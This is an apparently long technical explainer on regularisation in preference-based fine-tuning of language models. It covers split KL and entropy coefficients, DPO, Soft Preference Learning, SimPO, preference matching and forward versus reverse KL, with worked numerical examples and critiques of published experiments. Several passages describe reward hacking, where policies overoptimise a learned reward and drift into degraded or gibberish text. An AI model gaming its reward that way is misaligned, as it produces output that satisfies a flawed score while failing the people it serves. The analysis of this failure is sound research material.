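In the running example, the optimum changes with the two coefficients as follows.

| α | β | Policy (A, B, C) | Entropy | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.004 | Ordinary KL penalty |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 0.001 | Ordinary KL penalty, small coefficient |
| 2 | 1 | (0.250, 0.320, 0.430) | 1.074 | α above β: flatter |
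| 0.5 | 1 | (0.081, 0.215, 0.705) | 0.780 | α below β: sharper |
| Towards 0 | 1 | Always C | 0 | One response, the maximiser of r + β log π_ref |
| Towards 0 | 3 | Always A | 0 | One response, the maximiser of r + β log π_ref |
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.097, 0.250, 0.653) | 0.851 | Close to the preference odds |
| 1 | 0 | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | 0.832 | Policy odds equal preference odds |

The log-odds between two responses are the difference in their values of r + β log π_ref, divided by α. So β determines the order of the responses, while α determines how strongly the policy favours the higher-ranked ones. At β = 1, r + β log π_ref is 0.391 for C and −0.693 for A. At β = 3, it is −2.828 for C and −2.079 for A, so a policy with very little entropy almost always produces A, the worst response. The order of A and C switches at β = 2.18, the same value at which C overtakes A under the ordinary KL penalty,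 because α does not affect the order.

A high ratio α/β doesn't guarantee a varied policy. The setting α = 1, β = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 but less entropy than α = β = 1, because lowering β removed most of the pull towards A, which had been balancing the higher reward for C. The ratio is informative when β stays the same. For example, the policy is much flatter at α = 1, β = 0.1 than at α = β = 0.1. If α grows without limit while β stays fixed, the target approaches a uniform distribution over all responses, including those to which the reference gives almost no probability. If both grow together, it approaches the reference.

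### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Take a question with two possible answers that the reference policy finds equally likely, and suppose that 80% of people prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry reward difference is log 4. Under the ordinary penalty the target odds are 4^(1/β), which at β = 0.1 is about a million to one, so the policy gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues use this example and note that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. With separate coefficients, their general formula for two answers is

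π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p(y)^(1/α),

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. With an even reference, β drops out. The majority answer then gets 99.9% at α = 0.2, 94% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 1.

This amplification comes from a small coefficient on the entropy, so Slocum and colleagues are only partly right to attribute it to the KL penalty. At β = 1 the ordinary penalty also gives 80%, and with no penalty the policy would always give the majority answer. The ordinary penalty is flawed because a developer can't raise the entropy coefficient to 1 without also giving the reference policy full weight. If the reference favours the minority answer by nine to one, α = β = 1 gives the majority answer a probability of only 31%, while α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives it 76%.

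The value 1 has this meaning only when rewards are measured in Bradley-Terry log-odds. In the DPO-style loss, the labels set the units, but in RLHF developers may rescale the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, started from a desired policy, π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), and asked which penalties produce it. They call this property preference matching. Under such a policy, the odds of writing C instead of A equal the odds that a labeller prefers C to A.

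They start with an objective of the form E_{y∼π}[ r(y) + R(π(y)) ], where R is an unknown function. At an optimum, r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) is the same for every response. If the optimum also matches preferences, then r(y) = log π(y) plus a constant, so R must satisfy

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

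The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum. C₁ shifts the objective by a fixed amount, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of responses, which is also fixed. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy, and its coefficient must be 1.

Xiao and colleagues also let R vary between responses and find that only C₂ may vary. The KL penalty contains β log π_ref(y), which varies between responses but isn't part of C₂, so ordinary RLHF doesn't match preferences unless the reference is uniform and β = 1. This result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that optimisation is exact. Under similarly ideal conditions, with a table of probabilities and uniformly sampled pairs, *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a loss on preferences can also recover the optimum for reward plus entropy.

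The policy matches the Bradley-Terry reward, which may represent people poorly. In the earlier example with five raters, B had the highest fitted reward, so a preference-matching policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11, even though 60% of the raters like A best and nobody likes C best. Slocum and colleagues' result for more than two responses avoids such cases by assuming the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which the share of people who like a response best is proportional to exp(r).

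The number of wordings also matters. If the running example contained a second, equally bad wording of A, the two together would get 17% instead of 9%. A language model can write an enormous number of strings, nearly all of them meaningless, and each gets some positive weight. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this is why the method failed when they applied it directly. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so 2,344 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 2,344 equally likely tokens at each step. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48.

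Their remedy restores the reference term for unlikely text. It applies the entropy term where the reference probability exceeds a threshold and the KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any whole response has a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the threshold to individual tokens, whereas the theorem concerns whole responses.

They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF data and measured how far each policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. At β = 1, a threshold of 0.3 reduced this divergence for Llama-2-7B from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the best result was a drop from 1.16 to 0.68, at β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5. But in the Llama run, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

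In that run, the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards entropy. Values this small must be per-token averages. Multiplying them by the response lengths gives about 113 and 201 nats, so the entropy of whole responses, which the objective rewards, probably rose.

### Disagreement worth keeping and disagreement from error

Whether a policy should reproduce the split in people's preferences depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that answers "a higher minimum wage" 99% of the time hides the other views. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish.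 The chain needs to know whether the split is 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

Weak preferences are another reason to keep variety. Slocum and colleagues argue that RLHF will choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people hardly care which is used. How often it does so depends heavily on β. With a 51% preference and a reference model that gives both words equal probability, the favoured word appears 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

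When the minority labels are mistakes, however, a proportional policy reproduces them. If 80% of labellers recognise the correct answer to a factual question, the policy gives a wrong answer one time in five. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of it thought to be random noise. With an even reference, α = 0.1 turns a 63% majority into 99.5%, much as a vote among many raters would, while α = 1 keeps the errors. They suggest that this noise is one reason quality drops at large α, and they got their best results between α = β and α = 1.

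Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. However, neither objective adapts α to the prompt, and an 80–20 split in the labels is not enough on its own to tell whether raters had different values or were careless.

### Temperature for responses and for tokens

Raising the ordinary optimum for the same β to the power β/α and renormalising gives the split optimum. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β a global temperature. The sampling temperature T that users set at inference works similarly, but on each next-token distribution separately. It raises the probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalises them before the token is chosen.

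The two can differ on which response is most likely. Suppose again that A and B begin with the same token, C begins with another, and we start from the ordinary optimum at β = 3.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, α = β = 3 | 0.382 | 0.320 | 0.298 |
| Response-level temperature 2 (α = 6, β = 3) | 0.357 | 0.327 | 0.315 |
| Token-level temperature 2 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.394 |

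The token-level temperature turns C from the least likely response into the most likely. It flattens the choice of first token, where A and B together have 70%, without accounting for the later split of that probability between them. A response-level temperature always preserves the order of the responses by probability.

High token-level temperatures also damage fluency. Suppose that at each position 10,000 nonsensical tokens share a total probability of one in 10,000. A response of 100 tokens then has about a 1% chance of containing at least one of them at T = 1, and an 85% chance at T = 1.4. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO models at T = 1.4 produced fragments of code and invented words, while SPL models stayed readable at much higher ratios of α to β.

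The formula for the optimum doesn't explain this advantage. If each token's distribution did not depend on earlier tokens, the two temperatures would produce identical policies for responses of a fixed length. At α/β = 11, the highest ratio Slocum and colleagues tried, the exact optimum would produce mostly nonsense. A token with a reference probability of one in ten billion would keep a weight of 0.12, and a vocabulary of 32,000 contains thousands of such tokens at every position. The SPL models probably stayed readable because preference data contain no such text. Training therefore doesn't directly make it more likely, as with the unlabelled response C in the A–B example.

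The exact optimum also favours length, because there are more long responses than short ones and flattening the distribution gives each long response more weight. Suppose the DPO policy chooses among three equally likely tokens at each position. A response-level temperature of 1.2 then multiplies the total weight of responses of a given length by about 1.2 for every token they contain, so responses 50 tokens longer gain a further factor of about 9,500. This may partly explain why Xiao and colleagues' models wrote such long answers.

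SPL's entropy term also differs from the entropy bonus in PPO code, mainly in size. Reinforcement learning uses such bonuses to encourage exploration, and Slocum and colleagues say these bonuses tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than SPL's term. A bonus with coefficient c on response entropy gives α = β + c. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.001, the 80% majority in the earlier example still gets 99.9999% of the probability.

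### Tests of Soft Preference Learning

In their first experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps, using small adapters instead of updating all the weights. They fixed β at 0.1 and varied α/β from 1 to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with methods such as min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the most likely one.

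The experiments compared three measures of quality with three measures of diversity, mostly on 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. SPL offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a plain token temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method in six. However, quality fell as α rose, and a language-model judge rated some of the highest-temperature outputs as less diverse in content.

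The second experiment tested repeated attempts at mathematics problems. They took a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on conversations, trained it on UltraFeedback, and drew 128 solutions for each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from the harder MATH dataset. Best-of-128 accuracy counts a problem as solved if any of the 128 attempts is correct.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
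|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, hard | 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| MATH, medium | 1 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

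SPL helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and even there the result depended on the ratio. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL scored almost 10 percentage points higher than plain DPO at a ratio of 1.1, but almost 6 points lower at 1.2. On medium problems, plain DPO was better throughout. On easy GSM8K problems, plain DPO solved 34% at the first attempt, compared with 24% for SPL at a ratio of 1.1, though both exceeded 98% with 128 attempts. Results were mixed when min-p sampling was added to both methods, with DPO better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL better on hard MATH problems.

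The pattern follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N = 128, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.2 on an easy problem barely reduces the chance of success, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 on a hard one lifts that chance from 12% to 23%. Slocum and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater variance of p across problems, but the function is concave in p, so for a given average p, the expected number of problems solved is higher when p varies less.

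These gains are not evidence for proportional output, because at β = 0.1 a ratio of 1.1 means α = 0.11, which still turns an 80% preference into 99.9997%. The change matters more for long responses. If one solution's log-probability is 50 nats higher than another's at the ordinary optimum, the gap shrinks to about 45.

A third experiment measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, DPO made the base model more overconfident. SPL reduced calibration error below the base model's, and ratios slightly above 1 also gave somewhat higher accuracy than DPO.

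### The case for less entropy

Omura and colleagues report improvements in the opposite direction. They trained a similar Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds and tested it on GSM8K, the coding benchmark HumanEval, MMLU-Pro and IFEval.

| α/β | β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.01 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
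| 0.9 | 0.01 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.009 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 59.5 |

The gains are small, and on GSM8K they are within the reported error. Lowering both coefficients together, as in the last row, brings almost no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from the entropy coefficient alone. The results were less consistent with Llama-3.2-1B trained on HH-RLHF. IFEval rose from 22.6 to 23.7 at a ratio of 0.9, but HumanEval fell from 2.7 to 0.6.

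These scores come from sampling at a token temperature of 0 or 0.1. The value of α can affect them even though it doesn't change which response is most likely, because sampling at temperature 0 picks the most likely token at each step, not the most likely response. In the running example at β = 1, C is the most likely response at both α = 1 and α = 2. At α = 2, however, A and B together have 57% of the probability, so sampling selects their shared first token and ends up producing B. At α = 1 it produces C. Lowering the entropy during training can therefore help this kind of sampling find the best response.

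Omura and colleagues also allowed repeated attempts and tried several sampling temperatures for each model. On GSM8K, ratios below 1 generally did better than DPO. On HumanEval, a ratio of 1.1 did better with more than 100 attempts. They suggest that variety is more useful for coding problems because these often have several valid solutions.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Slocum and colleagues did not test ratios below 1, and plain DPO, which had the lowest ratio they tried, did best on easy and medium problems. The clearest disagreement is on GSM8K with many attempts, where Slocum and colleagues looked separately at the hardest problems and Omura and colleagues averaged over all difficulties.

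Omura and colleagues suggest choosing the ratio by training with ordinary DPO first and then varying the sampling temperature. They recommend setting α below β if lower temperatures improve results, and above β if lower temperatures make results worse. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality. If quality means average reward and no other constraint applies, the required level determines α. In the running example with β = 0, a minimum average reward of 1.5 corresponds to α ≈ 1.2.

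### Coding agents and larger models

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the split penalty to agents that edit software over many turns. The loss in its method, EntroPO, sums the log-probabilities of all the agent's actions, and the derivation assumes a deterministic environment. Preference labels come from unit tests, with passing code preferred to failing code.

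Yu and colleagues prove that α > β favours correct solutions that the reference policy rarely writes. If two correct solutions have equal reward and reference odds of nine to one, the ordinary KL penalty (α = β) keeps those odds, while α = 2β reduces them to three to one. The odds between two equally bad solutions shrink in the same way, although Yu and colleagues describe the effect as diversity specifically among correct solutions. Doubling α at fixed β also halves the reward's contribution to the log-odds of correct over incorrect code.

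When labels come from tests, passing code always beats failing code, so the loss has no minimum, as with DPO on unanimous labels, and the formula for the optimum doesn't describe where training ends. Two passing solutions also never appear in the same pair, so the effect on variety among them depends on how the network generalises from other comparisons.

The experiments covered several model families with up to 106 billion parameters, on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. With several attempts per issue, EntroPO clearly outperformed standard DPO and KTO and produced more varied solutions. Among open-weight models, a 30-billion-parameter version ranked first on SWE-bench Lite and fourth on SWE-bench Verified when the paper appeared. The rankings also depend on a selection stage that combines test results, a trained verifier and a preference based on length, so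 the comparison with DPO and KTO is better evidence for the entropy term. That comparison extends the finding for hard mathematics problems to larger models and longer tasks, again where only one of several attempts has to be right.

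## Maximum-entropy objectives without a reference policy

When the KL penalty has two coefficients, a developer can set β, the weight of the reference cross-entropy, to zero and keep α positive. This leaves

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + α H(π),

known in reinforcement learning as the maximum-entropy objective. It rewards high scores and variety, and π_ref no longer appears in it.

### The label loss without a reference

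With β = 0, the two-coefficient optimum loses its reference factor:

π*(y) = exp( r(y)/α ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp( r(y)/α ).

In the running example, this gives (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) at α = 0.5, (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) at α = 1, and (0.186, 0.307, 0.506) at α = 2.

DPO's change of variables gives r(y) = α log π*(y) + α log Z. The last term cancels as before, which leaves the loss

L(π) = −E[ log σ( α log π(y_w) − α log π(y_l) ) ].

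The loss depends only on the policy's own log-probabilities. At α = 1, its optimum is the preference-matching policy of Xiao and colleagues.

The maximum-entropy case is DPO with a uniform reference u. If u gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, then KL(π || u) = log 3 − H(π), so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards u differ only by a constant. The loss and the objective therefore have the same optimum under the same premises that give DPO and RLHF the same optimum. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) repeats DPO's proofs for this case.

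The supervised fine-tuned model still matters because training starts from it. As with other splits of the penalty, the implicit rewards don't start at zero, and at α = 1 the untrained policy's expected loss on the C–A pair is 1.144 instead of 0.693.

### SimPO's length normalisation and margin

The best-known method without a reference policy is Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). Its loss is

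L_SimPO(π) = −E[ log σ( (b/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (b/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ ) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response, b a positive coefficient (β in the original) and γ a fixed margin. The implicit reward is thus b times the average log-probability per token. *SimPO* reports better results than existing methods without exploiting length, and a simpler set-up. The saving in memory is less fundamental, since a footnote concedes that DPO can match it if the code runs the reference model separately.

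Çağatan and Akgün describe SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a temperature that adapts to length. The derivation above justifies dropping the reference policy and using log-probabilities as rewards, but not the length-dependent temperature or the margin, which they add afterwards by setting α = b/|y| and subtracting γ.

Length normalisation is almost justified. The normaliser's term becomes (b/|y|) log Z, which no longer cancels when the two responses differ in length. But one can start from a different objective,

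Σ π(y) [ r(y) − (b/|y|) log π(y) ],

and set its derivative to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The reward difference is then

(b/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (b/|y_l|) log π(y_l) + b( 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l| ).

SimPO omits the last term. With b = 10, which worked well in some of the original experiments, and responses of 50 and 25 tokens, that term has a magnitude of only 0.2. So SimPO without a margin comes close to optimising this objective, though its bonus is the policy's average negative log-probability per token, not its entropy.

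The margin has no such justification. Under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities of the two possible labels sum to one. With a margin of 1 and equal implicit rewards, each label has probability σ(−1) = 0.269, so they sum to only 0.54. The margin also changes the optimum when labels disagree. If training used only pairs of C and A, with α = 1 and no length normalisation, γ = 1 would raise the fitted gap from 2 to 2.88, making C 17.8 times as probable as A instead of 7.4 times. For either neighbouring pair, the gap would rise from 1 to 1.65. These two gaps sum to 3.30 rather than 2.88, so no policy can fit all three pairs at once, even though the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

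### What the preferences must reflect

A related theorem covers decisions made in several steps. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* considers people who compare two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. The training loss is the one above, with the policy's log-probabilities for actions multiplied by a coefficient k. The assumption is that people prefer a with probability

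σ( c [ Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′) ] ),

where c measures how consistently they choose the better action. Q* is the soft-optimal action value. It counts the reward that follows an action plus a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy at each step, provided that the agent acts optimally from then on. With uniformly sampled pairs and a separate probability for every action, the loss has a unique minimiser, proportional to exp( (c/k) Q*(s, a) ). This is the entropy-regularised optimum if k/c = λ.

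When an action is a whole response, Q* is the reward plus a constant, and the theorem reduces to the earlier derivation. For single tokens the assumption is much stronger. Suppose again that A and B begin with the same token and C with another. At λ = 1 the shared token has a soft value of log(e⁰ + e¹) = 1.313 and C's token a value of 2, so the assumption requires people to prefer C's token 66.5% of the time. Someone who judged each token by its best continuation would compare 1 with 2 and prefer C's token 73.1% of the time. The labels must therefore reflect how a partly random policy would continue, including its entropy bonus.

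An appendix extends the result to whole trajectories, assuming that people compare trajectories by a return that includes the entropy bonuses. In the example, A and B would each receive an extra 0.582 for the uncertain choice between them, which leads to the policy (0.127, 0.346, 0.526). The entropy-regularised optimum is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), so the two versions do not agree in this example, contrary to the appendix's claim. If people compared whole responses by reward alone, their preferences would lead to the optimum.

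The experiments use simulated control tasks and grid worlds, not language models. On six control tasks, the method matched or exceeded Soft Actor-Critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences* presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but the results support the algorithm more than the theorem. In these runs, the action with the higher estimated value always won the comparison, and the loss has no minimum when labels are unanimous.

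### Online training with an entropy bonus

If SimPO works offline, one might expect its underlying objective to work when the policy generates its own responses. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their optimiser, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), needs no separate value network because it compares each sample's reward with the average for other samples of the same prompt. The only intended difference between the two kinds of run was the penalised reward:

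KL-constrained: r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

maximum-entropy: r(y) − (b/|y|) log π(y)

The KL-constrained runs used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at every size. Çağatan and Akgün tried b = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the entropy bonus. Each run lasted about one pass through the data, with summaries of at most 53 tokens. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against the dataset's own summaries.

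| Model | Regularisation | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None (fine-tuned model only) | – | Win rate 30–35% |
| 1B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Win rate about 50–55% |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | More stable, reasonably strong |
| 1B | Entropy coefficient of zero | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
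| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No run beat the fine-tuned model |

Overoptimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising while the summaries get worse. The 1B model avoided it at the lower learning rate, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the stability came from the smaller steps. The 2.8B model collapsed even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün also trained the 6.9B model at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, tracking its reward, entropy bonus and KL divergence, and compared it with a single KL-constrained run. They conclude that maximum-entropy training consistently overoptimises, which is a little too strong given the stable 1B runs.

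In a well-tuned KL-constrained run, KL(π || π_ref) rose at first and then grew very slowly. Under the entropy bonus it grew almost linearly, even in the good 1B runs. The 2.8B model ended at nearly the same KL as the 1B model, yet only the larger one collapsed, so a KL distance that is safe for one model isn't necessarily safe for the other. The KL between successive policies also grew during maximum-entropy training. Under a KL penalty it stayed stable, even in a run that overoptimised because the penalty coefficient was too small. Tightening PPO's clipping range, which limits the size of each update, from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁴ didn't prevent the collapse.

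The entropy bonus shrank and stabilised in the successful runs but grew in the failed ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a policy that drifts into strange text for other reasons would probably also become less predictable.

They then reversed the sign and penalised entropy. The 1B model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 was competitive with the KL penalty. No setting worked for the 2.8B model. Low coefficients stalled it and high ones led to overoptimisation, the opposite of the pattern at 1B. The objective is awkward because every policy that always gives the same response is a local maximum, including the one that always writes A.

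The comparison has two weaknesses. Çağatan and Akgün ran more than 40 configurations with only one random seed each, and Ziegler and colleagues had found that the seed alone can change how far a policy drifts. A difference of a few points in win rate therefore means little, though chance is unlikely to explain why every 2.8B run failed. The entropy and KL coefficients are also on different scales. For a summary of 50 tokens, b/|y| lies between 0.0002 and 0.01, so the entropy bonus was 5 to 250 times weaker per nat than the KL penalty. That may be why the bonus made little difference to the 1B model. A stronger bonus might have changed the results, but not necessarily improved them.

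### Why entropy is not an anchor

Entropy depends on the probabilities, not on which responses have them. The policies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) both have an entropy of 1.030, as does a policy that assigns the same three probabilities to meaningless strings. A KL penalty distinguishes these cases because it includes log π_ref(y).

Suppose the running example had a fourth, gibberish response, D. The reference policy gives it a probability of one in a million, but the reward model wrongly scores it 3, higher than C.

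| Coefficient (β or α) | π*(D) under the KL penalty | π*(D) under the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 0.0007% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 29% |

The KL penalty also partly fails when β is small, but raising β pushes D back towards its reference probability, whereas no value of α can bring D below 25%. A larger α also gives more probability to every other bad response. If there were 10,000 meaningless strings with a reward of 0, the optimal policy at α = 1 would produce one of them more than 99% of the time, even if the reward model scored all of them correctly.

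Long responses also gain probability, as they did under a high response-level temperature. With three equally acceptable tokens at each position and equal rewards, 30-token responses together get 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times the probability of 20-token ones. If rewards are bounded and length is unlimited, Z is an infinite sum whose terms don't approach zero, so it diverges and no optimum exists. With the KL penalty, Z can't exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward, because the reference probabilities sum to one.

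Dividing the bonus by the number of tokens removes the incentive to produce long text. Çağatan and Akgün did this and also capped the length, so that incentive is unlikely to explain their failures. Their bonus still favoured improbable tokens, whether or not they made sense.

An entropy bonus can also do harm when the reward is correct. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, studied control problems and found that the bonus helps exploration and robustness but can cause failure in tasks that need precise, low-entropy behaviour. In the summarisation runs, by contrast, the policy exploits errors in a learned reward.

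### What a fixed dataset can hide

SimPO avoids much of this because its loss never evaluates the policy's own samples. The dataset contains mostly sensible text, and no term directly rewards gibberish. Like DPO's loss, SimPO's does not determine the probabilities of unlabelled responses. Suppose the data contain only A–B pairs and each response has its own adjustable log-weight. Starting from π_ref, training at α = 1 without normalisation or a margin ends with probabilities (0.219, 0.595, 0.186) for A, B and C. C stays near its reference probability of 0.2 because training began there, not because the objective keeps it there.

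Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's margin also replaces some of the reference's influence. In a DPO run with the 1B model, the batch average of the reference log-odds between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, much like a fixed margin. However, an average can hide large differences between pairs, like those in Yang and colleagues' data. The two terms also act differently on noisy labels, because the margin always pushes the policy towards the labelled winner, while the reference term pulls it towards A on a C–A pair whichever response the label favours.

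Çağatan and Akgün's offline experiments suggest that small updates matter more than the margin. They trained the 1B model with SimPO on TL;DR at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, and it overoptimised at every margin from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the dataset's responses fell sharply, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They also note that the original SimPO work matched DPO with no margin at all. But a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because one of SimPO's successful Llama 3 configurations used a higher rate than DPO. They suggest that stronger models and harder tasks leave more to learn before overoptimisation begins.

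## Changing the direction of the KL divergence

Ordinary RLHF involves two reverse KLs. The penalty is KL(π || π_ref), and maximising the penalised reward minimises KL(π || π*). A developer can swap the arguments of either one, and the results differ depending on which is swapped. Common training code also swaps the penalty's arguments by accident, because it computes the gradient of KL(π_ref || π).

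### Forward KL to the target

Minimising the forward KL from the target distribution, KL(π* || π), amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*. Such samples are hard to get, but responses from the reference policy can replace them if each carries a weight:

H(π*, π) = −E_{y∼π_ref}[ ( exp(r(y)/β) / Z ) log π(y) ].

This is a weighted response cross-entropy. At β = 1, the weights are 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C. π* minimises this loss over all policies, as it does the loss in KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. A developer can sample from the reference once, score the responses and fine-tune.

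The weights make training noisy. At β = 0.1, C's weight is almost 5 and the other two are close to zero, so four out of five samples contribute almost nothing to the policy update.

The two directions also lead to different errors when the policy class doesn't contain π*. In the earlier one-parameter class, which keeps B and C at 3 to 2, minimising the reverse KL averages their rewards and gives θ = 1.4. Minimising the forward KL averages exp(r) instead, so θ = log(0.6e + 0.4e²) = 1.52. The resulting policy, (0.179, 0.493, 0.328), gives A exactly its target probability. Its J is almost the same as that of the reverse-KL policy (0.926 against 0.927).

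It is much larger in the three-response example from Shi and colleagues, where the reverse KL at β = 0.1 gives up one good response to suppress the bad one. The forward KL keeps both good responses, but only by staying at the uniform policy, which writes the bad response a third of the time. This is the usual picture behind the saying that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers mass. (A mode is a region of high probability.)

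### From reward-weighted regression to recent methods

The weighted loss is older than language-model alignment. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced for reinforcement learning in 2007. Advantage-weighted regression (2019) replaced the reward in the weight with the advantage (the reward minus its expected value) and reused older data. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (2016) applied the same direction of KL to tasks such as translation. It has no reference policy and trains on outputs sampled in proportion to exp(r/β), where the reward r measures similarity to a known correct output.

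Methods that sample many responses, keep the best and fine-tune on them are a cruder version, in which each response gets a weight of one or zero.

Go and colleagues put both directions into one framework, f-DPG. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio of two probabilities, and both KLs are special cases. The gradient of any f-divergence from the policy to a target is an average over the policy's own samples,

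∇D_f(π || π*) = E_{y∼π}[ f′( π(y)/π*(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ],

so each divergence amounts to a different score for the sampled responses. With ρ = π*(y)/π(y), and leaving out constants that don't affect the expected gradient, the scores are as follows.

| Divergence | Score | A, B, C when π = π_ref, β = 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log ρ | −1.027, −0.027, 0.973 | −∞ | 6.9 |
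| Forward KL | ρ | 0.358, 0.973, 2.645 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + ρ)/2) | −0.387, −0.014, 0.600 | −0.693 | 6.2 |
| Total variation | ½ if ρ > 1, otherwise −½ | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

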